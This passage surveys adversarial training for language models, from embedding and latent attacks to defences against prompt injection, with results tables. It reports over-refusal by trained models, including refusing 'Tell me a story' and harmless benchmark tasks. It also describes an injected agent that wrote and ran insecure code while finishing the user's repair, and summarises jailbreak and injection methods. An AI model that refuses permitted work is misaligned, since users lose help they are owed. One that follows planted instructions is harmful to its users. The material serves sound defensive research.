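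Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common automatic search, uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, then tests hundreds of them to find one that helps. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one full attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2, an earlier method that trains chat models on GCG attacks, shortens the search but still needs 2,565 forward and five backward passes per adversarial example. That is 513 forward passes per backward pass, compared with one for PGD.

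### Perturbing vectors instead of words

Embeddings are ordinary numbers, so PGD works on them almost unchanged. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced VILLA, an early large-scale use of this approach that trains models to answer questions about pictures. VILLA perturbs either the word embeddings or the image features extracted by a separate network, but not both at once, and adds a penalty on changed predictions much like the one in TRADES.

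Each adversarial update used three attack steps and about three times the compute of an ordinary one. Gan and colleagues therefore trained their larger model with 425,000 ordinary updates followed by 75,000 adversarial ones. This took about as much compute as 650,000 ordinary updates, compared with 1.5 million if every update had been adversarial. Delaying attacks when training image classifiers saves compute in the same way.

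VILLA improved accuracy on ordinary inputs, as intended. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 74.9% on a standard question-answering test and from 62.8% to 65.7% on a harder test of commonsense reasoning. By contrast, adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gan and colleagues did not measure robustness to attacks, so their results show that the two-stage recipe is practical for this kind of model, but not that it protects the model from attacks.

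Xhonneux and colleagues applied the idea to the safety of chat models. Their method, continuous adversarial training, takes a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. Ten attack steps look for a small change δ to the request's embeddings that makes ŷ more likely. Training then minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

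The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains on ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u), since the model can otherwise learn to refuse everything. A variant, CAPO, replaces the third term with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Finding one adversarial example took 20 passes instead of 2,570. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as the method with all three terms. The perturbed vectors do not correspond to any real words, so it was not obvious that training a model to resist them would also help it resist text attacks.

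Continuous adversarial training helped in most tests. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 training and 10% after continuous training. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, resisted every attack in the main tests after CAPO training, but those tests used only 40 harmful requests, so a true attack success rate of 7% could have gone unnoticed. The same fine-tuning without the attack gave no robustness, so the perturbations matter. Training with a single attack step worked about as well as with ten, but reduced general ability slightly more.

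Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated it from only about four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, proving for simplified transformers that solve regression problems that training with larger embedding perturbations lowers a bound on the damage from added tokens. Training can also mix in a few attacks on real tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, MixAT, as more robust with a similar running time.

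Latent adversarial training applies the attack deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the internal activations at four layers, reasoning that deeper layers represent more abstract features. Their PGD attack steered the model towards a specific harmful answer, with a limit on the Euclidean size of the change at each layer. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, a chat model from Meta. "Combined training" means refusal training with attacks on both the embeddings and the deeper layers.

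| Measure | Original model | Refusal training only | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Combined training took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. On an older model, Llama-2-7B, R2D2 took 6,558 times as many as refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a much smaller gap in GPU-hours, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as combined training, probably because testing many candidate prompts runs efficiently in parallel. They also found, by hand, prompts that jailbroke the trained Llama-3 model.

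### Refusing harmless requests

A chat model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so testing its helpfulness is as important as attacking it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had learned to refuse commands. It answered the same requests, including harmful ones, when they were phrased as polite questions. Standard ability tests missed the problem because many don't use the chat format in which people use these models.

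The evidence on latent training conflicts. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. After latent training, compliance on XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests, fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported 99.8% compliance for a closely related Llama model. They used harmless requests that GPT-4 had written, and counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained certain stock phrases. That test is more lenient, but it can hardly explain a gap of 99 points. The 0.4% rate looks more like the result of a training run that went wrong for that model. Both teams had an interest in their own method doing well, and the Qwen result is bad enough that over-refusal is a real risk of latent training.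 Anyone who uses it should tune it against several sets of harmless requests.

### What robustness takes as models grow

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how these compute requirements change with model size. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, in sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion. Most experiments turned the models into binary classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or judging which of two replies is less harmful. An attack succeeds if adding tokens flips a correct answer. This is much simpler than a chat model's task, but it let them compare models across three orders of magnitude in size.

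Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, some much larger models were easier to fool than smaller ones.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. Each round used GCG to attack 200 new examples, then trained on a mix of 1,000 attacked and clean ones. The number of search steps rose from 8 to 64 over the run, much like an attack schedule for images. On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to under 20% after five rounds. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or rose.

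Adversarial training used very little compute compared with pre-training, the initial run on hundreds of billions of tokens. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the pre-training compute on each input succeeded half the time against undefended Pythia models. After adversarial training with 0.001% of the pre-training compute, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. That much adversarial training is estimated to take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations for the largest Pythia model and about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for the smallest.

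Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same robustness, but more compute in total, because each pass through them takes more operations. Developers would therefore prefer a large model if they lack good training attacks and a small one if they lack compute.

On the attacker's side, the odds of success grew roughly as a power of compute:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

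Here ρ is the success rate, κ is the attack's compute, and a and b are fitted constants. If a were 0.5, a hundred times more compute would multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a success rate of 1% to about 9%. Howe and colleagues found no strength at which the attack stopped improving.

Howe and colleagues then worked out how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the attacker gains if both keep doubling. Larger models shifted the whole curve of attacker compute against defender compute in the defender's favour. If that continued far beyond 12 billion weights, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending, but this is an extrapolation from classifiers. The defender trained on GCG attacks, and they point out that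 latent attacks would take less compute and might improve the balance for the defender.

Robustness carried over only partly to new attacks. Models trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that does not use gradients. When the attacker added tokens near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted attacks that added tokens at the start.

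### An attacker that learns with the defender

The attacker can itself be a language model that trains alongside the defender, so the attacks get harder whenever the defender improves, without a schedule. Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles:

1. The model, as attacker, receives a plain request. Half the requests are harmful and half are harmless. It rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless one to look suspicious.
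2. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten request. Each role reasons in private before it writes.
3. A separate classifier labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. The defender earns reward for a safe answer and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker earns the opposite, so it also wins by provoking a refusal of a harmless request.
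5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights from both rewards.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe if this game reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, which by assumption earns zero, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to an unsafe answer, with a negative reward, the attacker would do better by always sending it, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. The theorem gives little assurance in practice, because nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium, and a defender that refuses everything also counts as safe.

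The experiments are more useful. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, where "chat training" means ordinary training on harmless conversations at the same time.

| Training | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Compliance with harmless requests (XSTest) | Chat quality (win rate on AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, with chat training | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
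| Self-play | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, with chat training | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play did much better than training on fixed attacks and did not increase refusals on XSTest. Maintaining conversation quality required chat training, which reduced the safety gain by ten points. Self-play alone took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, a small increase compared with the thousands of extra passes that a token search needs.

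Attacks that adapt to the model remained a problem. After self-play, PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-weight model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of an attack that plans over several turns of conversation fell from 76%, but was still 66%. Liu and colleagues' figure of up to 95% better safety comes from a much easier test.

Training the attacker against a changing defender (self-play) also kept its attacks varied. When the defender stayed fixed, 86% of the attacks used one tactic, while with self-play no tactic made up more than 30%.

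### Training against injected instructions

Language models increasingly work as agents that read emails, web pages and documents on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. Refusing is a poor defence because the agent has to ignore the hidden instructions and still finish the user's task.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a stronger training attacker does not always produce a stronger defender. They compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both use reinforcement learning to write injections. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer 33%, and PISmith supplied many more training examples. But after adversarial training with reinforcement learning, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was less robust. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded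 against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

Training on PISmith's data produced the weaker defender in three of four such comparisons. Each comparison used only 40 tasks, so a single task accounts for 2.5 points and some of the comparisons are close to ties. The 20-point gap is less likely to be due to chance. He et al. think both attackers kept rewording a few tricks, so the defender learned little from the extra examples.

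Their remedy rewards the attacker for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, and the method condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. It then scores how well the list explains each new injection, from 0 to 1, and the attacker's reward is one minus the score. For example, a successful injection with a score of 0.2 earns a reward of 0.8.

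He and colleagues also found that training a Llama model with 8 billion weights on RL-Hammer's attacks made it complete fewer harmless tasks. The share fell from 40.2% to 29.9% with reinforcement learning, and to 15.5% when the model learned to copy recorded answers. *PIPETTE* instead gives feedback on individual tokens, so the model can learn which part of its behaviour went wrong. With both changes, adaptive attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of tasks on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use software tools, and the model completed nearly as many harmless tasks as before.

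*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results against prompt injections. The work started from Meta-SecAlign, which the paper calls the best-defended open model until then. Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple, fixed injections to prefer answers that ignore them. It resisted nearly all fixed attacks, but on an instruction-following test, an attacker allowed 800 attempts per task broke it in over 90% of cases.

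The first change is to train on strong attacks. For each training example, one language model proposes eight injections, the current defender responds to them, and another language model scores how far each response followed the injection. The next round starts from the best injection. The search runs for 30 rounds, which makes 240 attempts per example and 4.6 million across about 19,000 examples. Training an 8-billion-weight Llama model took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, not counting the attacking and scoring models, which ran on Google's servers.

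They also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer over a rejected one while keeping the model close to its original version. On injected inputs, the original version is exactly what the defender should move away from. SecPO compares against the original model's behaviour on the clean input instead:

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(\hat y\mid x)}\right]$$

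π_θ is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. x is the clean input, x′ is x with the injection added, y is the answer to the user's task, and ŷ is the answer to the injection. The loss falls as the ratio of y's probability to ŷ's under π_θ given x′ rises relative to the same ratio under π₀ given x. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

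For a single example, both losses push the model's weights in the same direction but with different strengths. Suppose an injection shifted the original model's preference by 5 units, after multiplying by β. Once training has moved the preference back by 5 units, the old loss scales its push by 0.007 and has practically stopped, while SecPO still scales its push by 0.5. Training with SecPO therefore concentrates on the examples where the injection worked best.

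The next table shows attack success on the instruction-following test for Qwen3.6-27B. None of the three attacks appeared in training.

| Attack | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | Strong attacks, old loss | Strong attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Tree search, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

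Stronger training attacks and the new loss both contributed to robustness. On AgentDojo, genetic search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 78.8% of tasks and against the SecPO model in 8.8% (seven of 80). Training barely changed the average score on six tests of ability, which was 88.9% before and 89.1% after. The trained model also resisted instructions written onto images, although its training used only text.

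Chen and colleagues trained the 27-billion-weight model on injections they had already found for the smaller Llama model, which cut the work to seven hours on eight GPUs. Image researchers would hesitate to call this adversarial training, since the attacks never adapted to the model being trained. The training still worked, perhaps because injections rely on wording that misleads many models in similar ways.

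Chen and colleagues found that perturbing embeddings was faster than searching for adversarial text but ineffective against prompt injections. Training against attackers that use reinforcement learning has had mixed results. *CoER* (2026) and ARLAS both take this approach, and ARLAS gained only about one percentage point on AgentDojo, even against fixed attacks.

Most of the injections that still worked against the SecPO model were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, according to a project's instructions, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran some insecure code, and the agent did so while completing the repair the user had asked for. On a large set of realistic agent tasks, the agent finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 cases where the injection succeeded, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack.

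### Deployed models

He et al. describe automated attacks followed by adversarial training as common practice in industry, but the details are mostly secret. According to Chen et al., production-scale recipes against prompt injection are proprietary, and companies have released only parts of them. Outsiders can test the finished models but cannot tell how much of their robustness comes from adversarial training rather than from filters and other safeguards.

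On the realistic agent tasks, injections succeeded 7.6% of the time against the SecPO model, 20.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 8.1% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking is uncertain because each model ran inside different agent software, but the SecPO model, which is open and has 27 billion weights, is at least competitive with far larger commercial models on this test.

Chen and colleagues also suspect that some commercial models refuse too much. AgentDyn, a test in which agents must change their plans in response to what they read, has only 60 harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 42 of them (70.0%), compared with 43 (71.7%) for the undefended Qwen model and 50 (83.3%) for GPT-5.5. The team found that many of Claude Opus 5's failures were refusals. They had no undefended version of Claude Opus 5 to compare against, so it is unclear whether adversarial training caused the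 refusals.
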